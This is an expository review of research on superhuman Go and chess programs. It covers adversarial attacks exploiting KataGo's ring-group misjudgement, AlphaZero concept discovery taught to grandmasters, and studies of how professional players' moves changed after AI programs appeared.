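David Wu, KataGo's designer, hypothesizes that the error may arise because the network judges a group by passing information from stone to stone. In a ring, the information would return to where it started. Without detecting that it had already covered those stones, the network would count the same liberties again and rate the group as very safe. KataGo's input marks groups with up to three liberties, so the network has to estimate larger numbers itself. The hypothesis would explain why the network always overestimates the group's safety, but nobody has confirmed it by tracing the computation.

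*Adversarial policies in Go* lists ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai, Golaxy and FineArt as sharing KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the attacker trained to beat KataGo won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but even the best humans almost never beat these programs.

People can also carry out the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on Wang's team, learned it from the game records. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* reported that he won 14 of 15 games without computer help during play. His opponent was the strongest program then available on KGS. He beat it even after giving it nine handicap stones, and he beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits each. A person could not do this by memorising one sequence of moves, so the programs must misjudge a whole class of shapes.

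### How the program's concept differs from the human one

A player who understands liberties can count them for a ring-shaped group without having seen one before. KataGo's counterpart of this concept is right for ordinary groups, and more reliable than human judgement in a complicated fight. But its answer also depends on whether the group forms a ring, which does not affect how many liberties the group has. KataGo's concept therefore differs from the human one, even though the two agree on almost every board that occurs in normal play.

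Probes fitted to ordinary games would probably not reveal the difference. Tomlin and colleagues' probes detected simple patterns almost perfectly in ELF OpenGo, even though it has the same weakness.

KataGo copes with a great deal that it has never seen, but fails badly on particular kinds of position. Marcus, in *David beats Go-liath*, reads the result too broadly, as support for an older suspicion that such programs rely partly on huge amounts of data "without true depth", and so might fail against strange styles of play. Wang and colleagues also tried several simple, strange strategies, such as playing at random along the edges, filling the board in a spiral and mirroring KataGo's moves, but none worked well once KataGo had even four visits per move.

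Superhuman programs also misjudge positions other than rings. Before training any attacker, the team built a position by hand in which Black has several separate columns of stones, with two empty points linking each column to the next. Black can always win by connecting two columns whenever White plays between them, and otherwise connecting any two that are still apart. Black's stones then surround a large white group and capture it. When KataGo plays both sides from this position, Black loses 40 per cent of the time. A person can see that following this rule wins the game, but KataGo has to find the right move again every turn, and one mistake is enough to lose. The position looks nothing like a real game, so it is weaker evidence about practical play than the ring.

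### Human errors, rare positions and more practice

Human players have blind spots too. Professionals all misjudged the early 3-3 invasion. No professional has faced an opponent that practised a million games against a frozen copy of them, as KataGo's attacker did, and such an opponent might find plenty to exploit.

One way to make the comparison fairer is to ask what an ordinary player would do in the program's place. Tseng and colleagues call a program *human-robust* if an ordinary player, taking over at well-chosen moments, could not consistently and deliberately get a much better result. Every program they tested fails this standard, because an amateur can stop the attacks almost every time, usually by capturing the stones inside the ring. They also point out that a novice is easy to teach, and that someone who knows how to beat one version of the ring attack almost certainly knows how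 to beat them all.

Rings are also very rare in normal play, so self-play gave the programs little training in judging them. This explains the error and means that the error will seldom mislead someone reviewing an ordinary game. But a player who can count liberties can judge a ring without having practiced.

More ordinary self-play training did not help. Tseng and colleagues found that two programs lost more often to the original attacker as they became stronger. Wang and colleagues noticed that an early version of KataGo made many unnecessary defensive moves when it was ahead, as beginners do, and that some of these moves happened to save a threatened group. A stronger program makes fewer such moves, so it may lose more often without having become worse at judging rings.

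Deeper search corrects some of KataGo's mistakes but not others. Of ten positions where it had chosen a losing move at 1,600 visits, it found a winning move in eight when given 500,000 visits. In five positions from games it had lost at a million visits per move, it still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

### Attempts at repair

In December 2022 Wu began starting about 0.08 per cent of KataGo's self-play games from ring positions. Wu had spent hours preparing contrasting examples, such as the same group with different numbers of liberties. Within months the original attacker could no longer win against KataGo with search, but further training of the attacker brought the wins back. The same thing happened after later repairs. Each row below shows a different attacker, trained or retrained to beat that version of KataGo:

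| KataGo version | Time spent training on ring positions | Attacker's wins at 4,096 visits | Attacker's wins with more search |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | none | 97% | 72% at 10 million visits |
| May 2023 | 5 months | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 visits |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 65% | 27% at 65,536 visits |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 75% | 56% at 65,536 visits |

The last attacker did better than its predecessor against the December 2023 version too, so the rising figures since 2023 do not show that KataGo got worse. The repairs worked against the attacks they targeted. After Wu added positions from the December 2023 attacker, that attacker's win rate fell from 65 per cent to 3. The next attacker won with a larger, more oblong ring. On the third attempt, Pelrine reproduced that attack by hand against the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits.

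Tseng and colleagues also found an error that does not involve rings. KataGo gives away two stones, apparently to capture one back. But a rule against repeating any earlier board position forbids the recapture, and one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo's input marks the moves that this rule forbids, and giving away the stones would gain nothing even without the rule. The attack won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits but was much less effective against deeper search.

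They then tried a more thorough defence, with nine rounds in which KataGo trained against the latest attacker and the attacker trained against the improved KataGo. In each round KataGo learned to win more than 95 per cent of games against the attacker it had practised on. The final attacker still won 59 per cent of games at 4,096 visits and 42 per cent at 65,536, using a different ring with a smaller group inside. KataGo seems to have learned about particular kinds of ring. If it had learned to count a ring's liberties correctly, changing the group inside should have made little difference.

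The repairs helped somewhat, because attacks then generally took more computation for each gain in win rate. Defending against a known attack also takes little computation, since training the attackers over the nine rounds took 18 times as much as training the defenders. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually remove the weakness.

Many people suspected that the networks' convolutional design caused this weakness. A reader commenting on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, a post by the team behind the attack, predicted that practice on known rings would only move the weakness around. Tseng and colleagues tested the convolutional explanation by training a Transformer entirely on its own self-play. It won two of three games against professionals, but a retrained attacker beat it 78 per cent of the time at 65,536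 visits. In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer confirms that this was still a ring attack. The convolutional design is therefore not the only cause. Self-play may also be a cause, since a program that meets only copies of itself never has to face an opponent who exploits its errors.

By September 2026, KataGo's public training had moved to Transformer models. These may handle rings better than the 16-layer network that Tseng and colleagues trained with far less computation, but there appears to be no published test of this.

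### Copying a program's judgement

A student reviewing one of these games with a vulnerable version of KataGo would see a win rate above 99 per cent for the side whose ring was about to die. Checking with Leela Zero might not help, because it can make the same mistake. KataGo and AlphaGo could also share a mistake about move 37, so their agreement does not prove that they are right.

A student can count the ring's liberties and reject the program's judgement. But people mostly want programs to teach them things they can't check this way, such as how much a wall is worth in the opening. A student who adopts the program's judgement there could be learning either a better concept of influence or a mistake that nobody has found yet.

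Wang and colleagues discovered the ring error when their attacker began to win, not by examining a network's internals. Players had studied with KataGo since 2019, apparently without anyone exploiting the error. The researchers compared KataGo's internal activity on boards with closed and open rings only after this discovery. Activity in a few channels about two thirds of the way through the network differed sharply, and training on ring positions had changed the same channels. The researchers did not alter those channels to see whether the evaluation would change, so the link is only a correlation. Like Du, they had to know beforehand what mattered on the board, and they had learned that from the attack.

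## Teaching experts a program's concepts: the chess experiment

When nobody has named a concept, researchers have no label to probe for and cannot build a pair of boards to test for it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) worked around this problem in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. They extracted unnamed concepts from AlphaZero, taught them to four of the world's best chess players, and counted how many of AlphaZero's moves the players found before and after the teaching. *PNAS* published a revised version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, in March 2025.

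This experiment used AlphaZero and chess, but it is relevant to Go because AlphaZero learned both games by nearly the same method. The experiment also tested people directly, whereas Zhou and colleagues only asked professionals what they thought of KataGo's shapes.

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a "unit of knowledge", meaning that it helps with some task and contains nothing irrelevant. They look for a *direction* in the network's internal activity, a list of weights, **v**, with one weight for each number in a layer. As with a linear probe, the weighted sum of those numbers measures how strongly the concept is present, but they use AlphaZero's search instead of labels to find the weights.

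### From search lines to a direction

Schut and colleagues first looked for positions likely to involve advanced concepts. They took two versions of AlphaZero from late in its training, 75 Elo points apart, which means the stronger would score about 61 per cent against the weaker. They kept the positions from AlphaZero's games where the two versions' policy networks preferred different moves. The stronger version probably learned the concepts it uses in these positions late in training.

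AlphaZero then searched each position. The search produces a preferred line, which is the sequence of moves for both sides that it rates best, and many worse lines that it visits less often or rates lower. If the network's activity along the preferred line differs consistently from its activity along the worse ones, that difference may be the reason for the plan. Schut and colleagues discarded pairs of lines with similar ratings, since the choice between them could be arbitrary.

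For each concept, a computer solves this problem:

$$\min \lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}^{+}_{t} \;\ge\; \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}^{-}_{t,j} \quad \text{for all } t \le T,\; j \le \tilde{T}$$

Here **z**⁺<sub>t</sub> is the layer's activity after *t* moves of the preferred line, and **z**⁻<sub>t,j</sub> is its activity after *t* moves of a worse line that branches off at move *j*. *T* is the length of the preferred line. T̃ is the latest branching point, normally five moves before the end, which leaves enough of each line to compare. The inequality requires the concept to be at least as strong on the preferred line as on the worse line at every step. ‖**v**‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and making it small pushes most weights to zero. The problem is *convex*, which means that if small changes can't improve a solution,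 it is the best one overall, so a computer can find it reliably.

In an invented example, a layer has only three numbers. On the preferred line they are (5, 3, 4) after one move and (6, 2, 4) after two. On a worse line they are (3, 3, 5) and (4, 3, 4). The first number is two higher on the preferred line both times, while the others are equal or lower. The direction (1, 0, 0) therefore separates the lines with a single non-zero weight. A list of zeros would also satisfy the inequality as written, so the calculation must require a minimum gap between the two sides.

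A plan can also be good because it prevents something, such as the loss of a piece. In that case the concept is weaker on the preferred line, so the inequality is reversed. If a concept matters only to the player carrying out the plan, the comparison uses only every second move.

Schut and colleagues concentrated on two layers near the network's output, each with 16,384 numbers rather than three, because AlphaZero's games seemed to contain more there than human games do. They fed the network 17,184 positions from grandmaster games and the same number from AlphaZero's, then counted the independent directions in which its activity varied. In one layer there were 7,857 for the grandmaster games and 8,269 for AlphaZero's, and in the other 6,544 and 6,771. The counts for the raw boards were nearly equal (730 and 728), so the difference arises inside the network. It is only 3 to 5 per cent, though,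 and an extra direction may not be an idea that anyone could use.

### Filtering for teachable and new concepts

The optimisation finds a direction for almost any set of lines, including directions that fit only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether each candidate direction could improve another network. They collected *prototypes*, positions where the inequality holds for that direction, and set some aside for testing. The student was the latest version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than a fifth of the test positions. They trained it to match the final version's move probabilities on the remaining prototypes, then counted how often the two agreed on the test positions.

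For comparison, other students learned from random positions in AlphaZero's games. Those trained on prototypes of a concept improved considerably more on that concept. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they reached a level that would have taken between 10,000 and 250,000 training steps of self-play. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts.

The students received only positions and moves, never the direction itself, so the result shows that the direction can be used to select useful exercises. It is less clear how far those exercises share one idea, because students who had studied a concept's prototypes also did better on random positions than students who had studied random positions. Some of the prototypes' value may be that they are instructive positions in general.

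The second filter concerns novelty. From the network's activity on human games, Schut and colleagues calculated a set of basic directions, **u**<sup>human</sup>, ordered by how much of the variation they account for. They did the same for AlphaZero's games, then tried to rebuild each concept from the first *k* directions of each set:

$$\text{novelty} = \min_{\beta} \Big\lVert \mathbf{v} - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i \mathbf{u}_i^{\text{human}} \Big\rVert^2 \;-\; \min_{\gamma} \Big\lVert \mathbf{v} - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \gamma_i \mathbf{u}_i^{\text{AZ}} \Big\rVert^2$$

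The coefficients β and γ are the amounts of each basic direction that give the closest match, so each term is the remaining error. A concept passed if the error was larger with the human directions for every value of *k* they tried. This test removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts.

The test is weaker than the word "novel" suggests. A concept passes if AlphaZero's directions leave a smaller error than the human directions for every *k*, even if the errors are as close as 0.29 and 0.30. It need not be absent from human games. The candidates also came from AlphaZero's games, so the results are likely to tilt slightly towards AlphaZero's directions. And the human games show only what grandmasters played, which leaves out ideas they know but seldom get to use.

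*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) provides independent evidence that the later layers of a strong chess network move away from human concepts. In a Transformer that plays at grandmaster level, concepts such as control of the centre could be read from the early layers with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but from deeper layers with only 50 to 65 per cent. This makes the late layers a sensible place to look for new chess concepts, but it doesn't show that they contain any, since those layers also have to produce a choice of move.

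Schut and colleagues accept that novelty is partly a matter of judgement. Almost any advanced chess idea is related to a general one, such as giving up a piece for long-term advantage. They argue that such an idea can still be new in how it applies to particular arrangements of pieces, and they chose a numerical test to avoid arguing over each case.

### Four grandmasters

The four participants ranked in the top 0.004 per cent of internationally rated players, and all had held a world championship title of some kind. The journal version does not name them, but *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a chess player's Lichess post about the preprint, lists them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Kramnik and five of the six researchers who ran this experiment had already co-written the study by McGrath and colleagues on human concepts in AlphaZero.

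Each player received three or four concepts that no other player received, with four puzzles for each concept. In the first phase, players chose a move in every position and wrote down their thoughts. In the second, they saw the same positions again with AlphaZero's preferred move, its main line and some variations. In the third, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Schut and colleagues randomly assigned the puzzles to the first or third phase. They gave players a fixed amount of time to learn the concepts because players of this rank have little time to spare.

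Nobody told the players what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. A move counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Together | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

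All four players improved, although the fourth found only one more move than before. After the lesson, they did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

### A bishop that goes the long way round

The first puzzle for one of the concepts shows what the players had to learn. For White's ninth move, the grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural choice that brings a piece into play and helps control the centre. AlphaZero puts the bishop on g5 instead. Black drives it away by advancing a pawn from h7 to h6, and the bishop then retreats to e3, the square the grandmaster chose.

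The detour's only apparent effect is to move Black's pawn from h7 to h6, but this matters a few moves later. In AlphaZero's main line, Black moves a knight, opening a bishop's attack on White's queen. White takes the knight instead of saving the queen, Black's bishop takes the queen, and White takes the bishop. By the usual count, White has given up nine points for six. White still stands better because Black's king is exposed with the pawn on h6. The same sequence would lose for White if the pawn were still on h7.

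In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move to d2, partly to prepare a pawn advance to b4, close to White's own king, where Black can capture the pawn. The sacrifice gains space when Black is badly placed to respond, although players learn not to open lines near their king. After seeing the solution, the grandmaster called the queen move "useful" because it keeps a black knight out, protects a pawn and puts the queen on a better square if the b-pawn advances, but called the pawn advance itself "not natural". The grandmaster found none of the four moves for this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

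In the comment, the player explains one move in one position but does not say what the two puzzles have in common. Schut and colleagues also have trouble saying this, and they concede that the exact link between the examples may not be clear. They describe the concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive purposes, often by improving the placement of a piece. That description would fit a large share of good chess games.

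They also tried to relate the concept to known ones by graphing how strongly and how often it goes together with concepts that people have already labelled. The graph linked it to White's control of space and to recapturing material. Those connections are consistent with both puzzles, but a player could not use them to find the bishop move.

In other comments, the grandmasters praised the moves but were less specific about the ideas. They described the moves as "clever" and "something new", and one called a plan a "very nice idea which is hard to spot".

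### What else could explain the improvement

The experiment covered only four players and 13 concepts, and Schut and colleagues call it a "preliminary human study" and a proof of concept. Even so, their statistics seem to overstate how certain the gain is. The journal version reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero. But the changes are whole numbers of puzzles that add up to 11 over 13 concepts, with eight rises and two falls. Even the narrowest spread that fits those figures gives a standard error of about 0.32, so the gain is at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. A cruder check counts only rises and falls, ignoring their size. If scores were as likely to fall as to rise, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11 per cent of the time.

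The lack of an untaught comparison group is a more serious problem. Some of the improvement may have come from practice with this kind of puzzle. The players may also have worked out that the natural move was usually wrong and started looking for a strange one, without learning any particular concept. After seeing 12 solutions, the grandmaster who began with the obvious bishop move had good reason to look for a stranger one.

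Schut and colleagues raise this possibility. They answer that top players search for non-obvious ideas all the time, so a few surprising solutions should influence them less than they would influence weaker players. This is reasonable, but the players missed three quarters of the moves in the first phase, so there were many that a general hint could have helped them find, and it would only have to account for 11 extra correct answers.

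When Schut and colleagues taught networks, they compared students that had studied a concept with students that had studied random positions from AlphaZero's games. They did not do this with people. They could have measured how much of the grandmasters' gain was general by having them study solutions to one set of concepts and then solve puzzles from another. This would have taken more of the players' time, and Schut and colleagues preferred to cover as many concepts as possible because they could not tell beforehand which ones people could learn.

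The time limit could have hidden some learning too. Schut and colleagues suggest that players with unlimited time might gain deeper insights. They would also like to let players try their own moves against AlphaZero and see its replies. A grandmaster who preferred moving the bishop to e3 immediately could then have played on and found out why the pawn on h7 matters.

A different objection, in the Lichess post, is that provoking a weakness with a bishop is an old idea that grandmasters know well. They may have rejected the move because they did not see the queen sacrifice several moves later, in which case they lacked AlphaZero's ability to calculate, not its concept. The example supports this reading, since the detour's whole value depends on one surprising capture.

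Studying 12 to 16 of AlphaZero's solutions is unlikely to have made anyone better at calculating, however. If the gain is real, the players must have learned something about where to apply the ability they already had. Schut and colleagues suspect something similar. They think people and AlphaZero may use many of the same ideas but apply them in different positions, because human players have habits about which ideas are relevant. Learning that a familiar idea applies to a wider or different set of positions still changes how a player groups positions. This is a smaller discovery than an idea new to chess, but the experiment supports it better.

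Teaching by example also leaves it uncertain what the players learned. Schut and colleagues defend the method by arguing that chess coaches often teach with themed puzzles, that automatically written explanations can be wrong, and that any description in words would make a new idea more like old ones. But a player could draw many different lessons from four solved positions. They might start looking for quiet moves that provoke a pawn, or for sacrifices that leave a king exposed, and either habit would find some of the right moves. Because the concept is never stated, neither the player nor the researchers can check whether the player learned the one in AlphaZero's network.

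### Later work, and the missing test in Go

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the grandmaster experiment, in chess or in Go. AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary, so another team would have to start from an open program. Schut and colleagues have released all the puzzles but withhold the players' individual answers for privacy.

Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, applied the first part of that approach to Leela Chess Zero, looking for concepts but not trying to teach them to anyone. The method also contrasts better and worse lines from the search, but it extracts many features at once with a sparse autoencoder, which has one group of features for what the lines share and another for what distinguishes them. The distinguishing features were only slightly informative. When a probe used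 them to pick out positions from the better lines, 57.5 per cent of its picks were right. The examples that Poupart selected seem to correspond to protecting pieces and to threats by a rook, which any club player knows.

In *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) generated written descriptions of a chess program's strategies and had people and language models play by them. According to Press and Golubev, the players had to use the plan against different replies from the opponent, so remembering one line was not enough. Cui and colleagues found language a promising way to communicate strategies, but descriptions made up purely of concepts had limitations. This suggests that attaching a name to each direction may not be enough to fix the grandmaster experiment.

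Press and Golubev asked 15 titled chess players to compare pairs of explanations for why one position was better than another. The players preferred explanations based on discovered rules to those a language model wrote directly in 59.9 per cent of 232 answers, but the margin of error includes an even split. Two players who judged the same pair agreed only 63 per cent of the time. The players did not solve new positions afterwards, so the study measured only which explanations they liked. It did not include Go players.

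Been Kim, the senior author of the grandmaster experiment, has proposed a more ambitious way of teaching. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical version of AlphaZero built on a language model. It would work out what a player already understands, invent a word for an unfamiliar concept, set puzzles just beyond the player's reach and answer questions about them. The grandmaster experiment did not put its concepts into words or let players ask questions. The proposed system would do both, but no experiment has tested it. Kim and colleagues also expect such teaching to be hard to evaluate, because every conversation would be different.

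A Go version of the original experiment looks feasible. KataGo is freely available in successive versions, its search produces better and worse lines, and its games can be compared with large collections of professional ones. However, KataGo's misjudgement of ring-shaped groups could pass both the teachability and novelty tests. The teachability test measures agreement with the teacher, and a student network can learn an error as easily as an insight. The novelty test favours concepts missing from human games, and human players do not make this error. Before teaching professionals a new concept from KataGo, researchers would also have to check that the recommended moves hold up against opponents trained to refute them.

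## Professional games before and after the programs

Go professionals have been studying superhuman programs for years, and records of their tournament games exist from before and after they started. Players are not allowed to consult a program during a game, so unless they cheat, any improvement must come from what they learned beforehand. Several research teams have measured whether professionals' moves improved and, if so, when and at what stage of the game.

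### Scoring a move against a program's choice

Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, compared each professional move with the one Leela Zero would have chosen in the same position:

$$\text{gap} = V(\text{after the program's move}) - V(\text{after the player's move})$$

*V* is Leela Zero's estimate of the player's chance of winning. If the estimate is 55 per cent after the move Leela Zero would choose and 52 per cent after the player's move, the gap is 3 percentage points. A player who chooses the program's move has a gap of zero.

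They scored 1.36 million moves that Korean professionals played between January 2014 and March 2020. They also collected the results of 30,995 games among 357 professionals, but many had no full record. At the average length of 216 moves, the scored moves amount to about 6,300 games. The average gap was 3.49 points and the median 1.68, so a minority of large mistakes accounts for much of the average.

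Using Leela Zero to judge play is a problem because players also studied it, so a player who copied one of its mistakes would get a better score. Shin and colleagues therefore checked the measure against game results and found that winners had an average gap of 3.43 points and losers 3.88.

The study also included a 13-year-old professional who secretly used a program in an online game in 2020 and later confessed. Over the first 50 moves, her average gap was 1.02 points in that game and 2.35 in her 51 other games. This confirms that the measure detects play that resembles a program's. It also shows that a player can improve her score just by copying a program's moves.

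### Moves alone, then moves with analysis

The programs became available in stages, which gave Shin and colleagues a *natural experiment*, a comparison that no researcher had to arrange. From March 2016, professionals could study AlphaGo's games but not use the program. Leela Zero became public on 25 October 2017. With tools such as Lizzie, players could then load any position and see the program's candidate moves, the win rate for each and the predicted continuation. They could also try their own moves and see the program's replies.

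The gap barely changed after AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol. It fell markedly after Leela Zero's release, but only in the first 50 moves. For moves 51 to 140, the averages before AlphaGo and after Leela Zero were almost the same.

Something other than the programs might have caused the fall, so Shin and colleagues compared players doing South Korea's compulsory military service with other players. Those in the military could compete about once a month at most and had little time or computing power to study with a program. After Leela Zero's release, the gap fell by 0.28 points more among the other players than among those who had spent at least six months in service without access (standard error 0.09). In the earlier period, when only AlphaGo's moves were available, the difference was 0.08 (standard error 0.13). Military service had no clear effect on the gap in 2015, before either program,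 so service alone probably does not explain the result.

Shin and colleagues conclude that experts learn from a program's reasoning process, not just its moves. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that players improved. The margin of error around 0.08 includes 0.28, so the military comparison does not rule out an equal benefit from AlphaGo's games. Players also had only a handful of those games to study until January 2017, more than halfway through the first period. Besides lacking the programs, soldiers may have missed their colleagues' discoveries and discussions. That would have mattered less in 2015, when there were fewer new ideas to miss.

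Leela Zero's release also changed several things at once. The essayist Karlsson suggests that open programs may have helped players by exposing them to an enormous number of good moves, rather than by giving them insight into the program's reasoning. Leela Zero displays little that could be called reasoning, since players still have to work out for themselves why a move lowers the win rate.

### Better opening moves

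Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, applied a similar measure to the first 30 moves of 24,973 games that professionals from several countries played between 2015 and 2019. They compared moves made before and after February 2017, when an update of Leela, the forerunner of Leela Zero, first made a superhuman program public. Before then, players' moves lowered their win rate by an average of 2.47 percentage points compared with Leela Zero's choice. Afterwards the average loss was 0.756 points, or 30.5 per cent, smaller.

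Shin and colleagues found little change in a period that includes February 2017, but the two results are compatible. Choi and colleagues estimate that the improvement was only about 0.2 points in the first full quarter after the update and later grew to as much as 1.3, so most of it came after Leela Zero's release.

Choi and colleagues did not know which players used programs, so they compared groups that probably used them to different degrees. Players under 27 improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than older ones. Players from China and South Korea improved more than those from Japan, where AlphaGo had attracted less interest. The 2015 release of Crazy Stone, a program much weaker than professionals, had no visible effect. These results make it likely that the superhuman programs caused the improvement.

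Younger players' win rate against older players also rose, from 53.1 per cent in 2015 and 2016 to 58.5 per cent in the next three years. This result matters because it does not depend on any program's evaluations. Adjusting for rank and other differences reduces the rise to 2.4 percentage points, and Choi and colleagues attribute only about a fifth of that to better opening moves.

Shin et al. (2023) studied a much longer period in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, which covers 5.8 million professional decisions from 1950 to 2021. They define *decision quality* as 100 minus the gap, so the move in the earlier example would score 97. Their analysis stops at move 60, and they define *novelty* as 60 minus the number of the first move that departs from every earlier game in the database. A game that becomes new at move 20 has a novelty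 of 40, and one that becomes new at move 10 has a novelty of 50.

According to Scientific American, the quality of professional players' decisions stayed fairly level for 66 years and began to climb after AlphaGo's victories in 2016 and 2017. Moves also became more novel, and the more novel moves tended to be better. Shin et al. suggest that the programs encouraged players to abandon tradition and explore, which may have improved their decisions.

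Novelty and quality could also rise together if players were copying programs rather than exploring for themselves. Suppose a professional copies a Leela Zero corner sequence that nobody has used in a recorded game. The game counts as novel from an early move, and the copied moves score well because a program recommended them.

### Memorised sequences

Shin et al. considered whether players had simply memorised the programs' moves. If so, they reasoned, the improvement should disappear once a player leaves the program's preferred line, once the position becomes new, or later in the opening. It persisted in all three cases, so they judged memorisation an unlikely explanation.

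In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* (September 2025), the competitive Go player tuesdaybornwhale argued that these tests fail because Go players memorise local sequences rather than whole boards, and these sequences hardly affect one another early in the game. In one of the player's practice games, the positions from move 7 onward did not appear in a database of 80,000 games, yet at move 36 both players had still played only local moves they had memorised. Departing from the program's first choice also proves little, because early positions often have more than ten moves of nearly equal value, and professionals know the replies to many of them.

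Arithmetic supports the objection. A player who knows just 20 sequences for each of the four corners can combine them in 160,000 ways, twice the number of games in that database, so a new board can consist entirely of familiar parts. The tests therefore cannot rule out that the players were relying on memory, though the arithmetic does not prove that they were.

The breakdown by stage of the game also fits memorisation. Shin and colleagues found no improvement between moves 51 and 140 in their Korean games. In the data from Choi and colleagues, younger players' extra improvement averaged 0.203 points per move over the first 30 moves and 0.050 over the first 180, which implies only about 0.02 for moves 31 to 180, a tenth of the opening figure. Choi and colleagues think programs help most in the opening because players are most uncertain there, but the opening is also where positions recur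 and memory is most useful.

Tuesdaybornwhale concludes that the programs have had a minimal effect on human performance. In the opening, the size of the effect depends on the unit. Lost win rate fell by 30.5 per cent, but early in a game the win rate reacts strongly to small differences in score. On tuesdaybornwhale's computer, reducing White's bonus from 7.5 points to 6.5 lowers White's win rate on an empty board from 60 to 44 per cent. An improvement of 0.756 percentage points on each of a player's 15 moves adds up to about 11 percentage points of win rate, which is equivalent to roughly 0.7 points on the board. The conversion is rough, since programs differ, but it suggests that professionals gained less than one point each from better openings, and that this gain mostly cancels out when both players have improved.

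### After the opening

The evidence that professionals have not improved after the opening is weaker. Shin and colleagues' data end in March 2020, less than two and a half years after Leela Zero's release, and Choi and colleagues' data end in 2019. The longer study runs to 2021 but covers only the first 60 moves. Professionals may have needed more time to learn middle-game play from the programs, where positions rarely repeat.

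Win rates can also hide improvement. As tuesdaybornwhale points out, no move can lower a 10 per cent chance of winning by 15 percentage points. A mistake lowers the win rate far more in an even game than in one that is nearly lost. If better openings now keep games close for longer, later mistakes would lower the win rate more than they used to, even if players made fewer of them. Measuring mistakes by the points they lose on the board would largely avoid this problem.

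Positions may also have become harder. Cerioli and colleagues use the dependencies between groups and contested areas to calculate a measure they call *tension*, which is high when many parts of the board are unsettled and a move in one affects the others. They added up the average tension over the first 200 moves of professional games, using about 150 games for each four-year period, and found that it rose between 1980 and 2026. Professionals whose average mistake stayed the same size while their positions became harder would have improved, but the studies of move quality do not adjust for this.

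Higher tension does not necessarily mean better play. Tension falls as amateurs get stronger, and random moves produce more of it than professional moves do. The rise began around 2008, eight years before AlphaGo. Cerioli and colleagues note that this coincided with early programs that used tree search, such as Crazy Stone. But those programs were far weaker than professionals, and Choi and colleagues found no improvement after Crazy Stone's 2015 release. Tension peaked between 2016 and 2019 and has stayed above its old level, so AlphaGo and its successors may have accelerated a change already under way.

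### Fewer corner sequences

The evidence that the programs' openings spread is clearer. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) examined corner sequences in professional games from 2003 to 2021, taking the first eight alternating moves in the first corner that the players contested. A sequence that had almost never appeared before Leela's release became the most popular afterwards, and its share rose to 18.7 per cent. The combined share of the top four sequences stayed between 8 and 13 per cent for about 15 years, then jumped to 37 per cent. The chance that two randomly chosen games used the same sequence rose from about 1 in 200 to 1 in 20.

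*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) seems to contradict this. Beheim analyzed 118,348 games played between humans since 1600 and concludes that the programs caused only a modest and short-lived disruption. Opening variety was lowest in 2012 and rose moderately when the programs arrived. The mix of openings changed sharply in 2018, and then the rate of change returned to its earlier level.

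The two studies measure different things. Beheim's main measure covers only the first two moves, which usually go in separate corners. Players can start traditionally and then follow a program's advice when the first fight begins, for example with an early 3-3 invasion. Beheim also compares each year's openings with those of the year before, so a low rate of change means players have settled on their choices, not that they have gone back to the old ones.

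*Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) cites Beheim's results as a reason not to blame AI alone for growing sameness. Variety in the first moves peaked in the early 1980s and declined as many small groups of players gave way to a few large ones. That gradual process cannot easily explain a sudden rise in shared corner sequences after 15 stable years. However, closer contact between players may have helped the new sequences spread quickly.

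None of these studies recorded how much each player used a program. In chess, *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) measured how much feedback each player had received from programs, and found that the variety of openings decreased as feedback increased (a correlation of −0.59). This supports the idea that players who consult the same programs become more alike, but players who seek more feedback may also differ in other ways.

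### Copying and understanding

The strongest professionals adopted the new corner sequences most readily. In 2021, when players in the top tenth began a corner sequence, they chose one of the ten most common 66.8 per cent of the time, compared with 52.6 per cent for the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues argue that because programs do not explain their moves, players need a high level of skill to see why a sequence works and how to continue from it. That is plausible, but top players may also prepare more thoroughly. Professionals now spend less time on these sequences and more on the later game, which is what we would expect if they had prepared the moves at home, whether or not they understood them.

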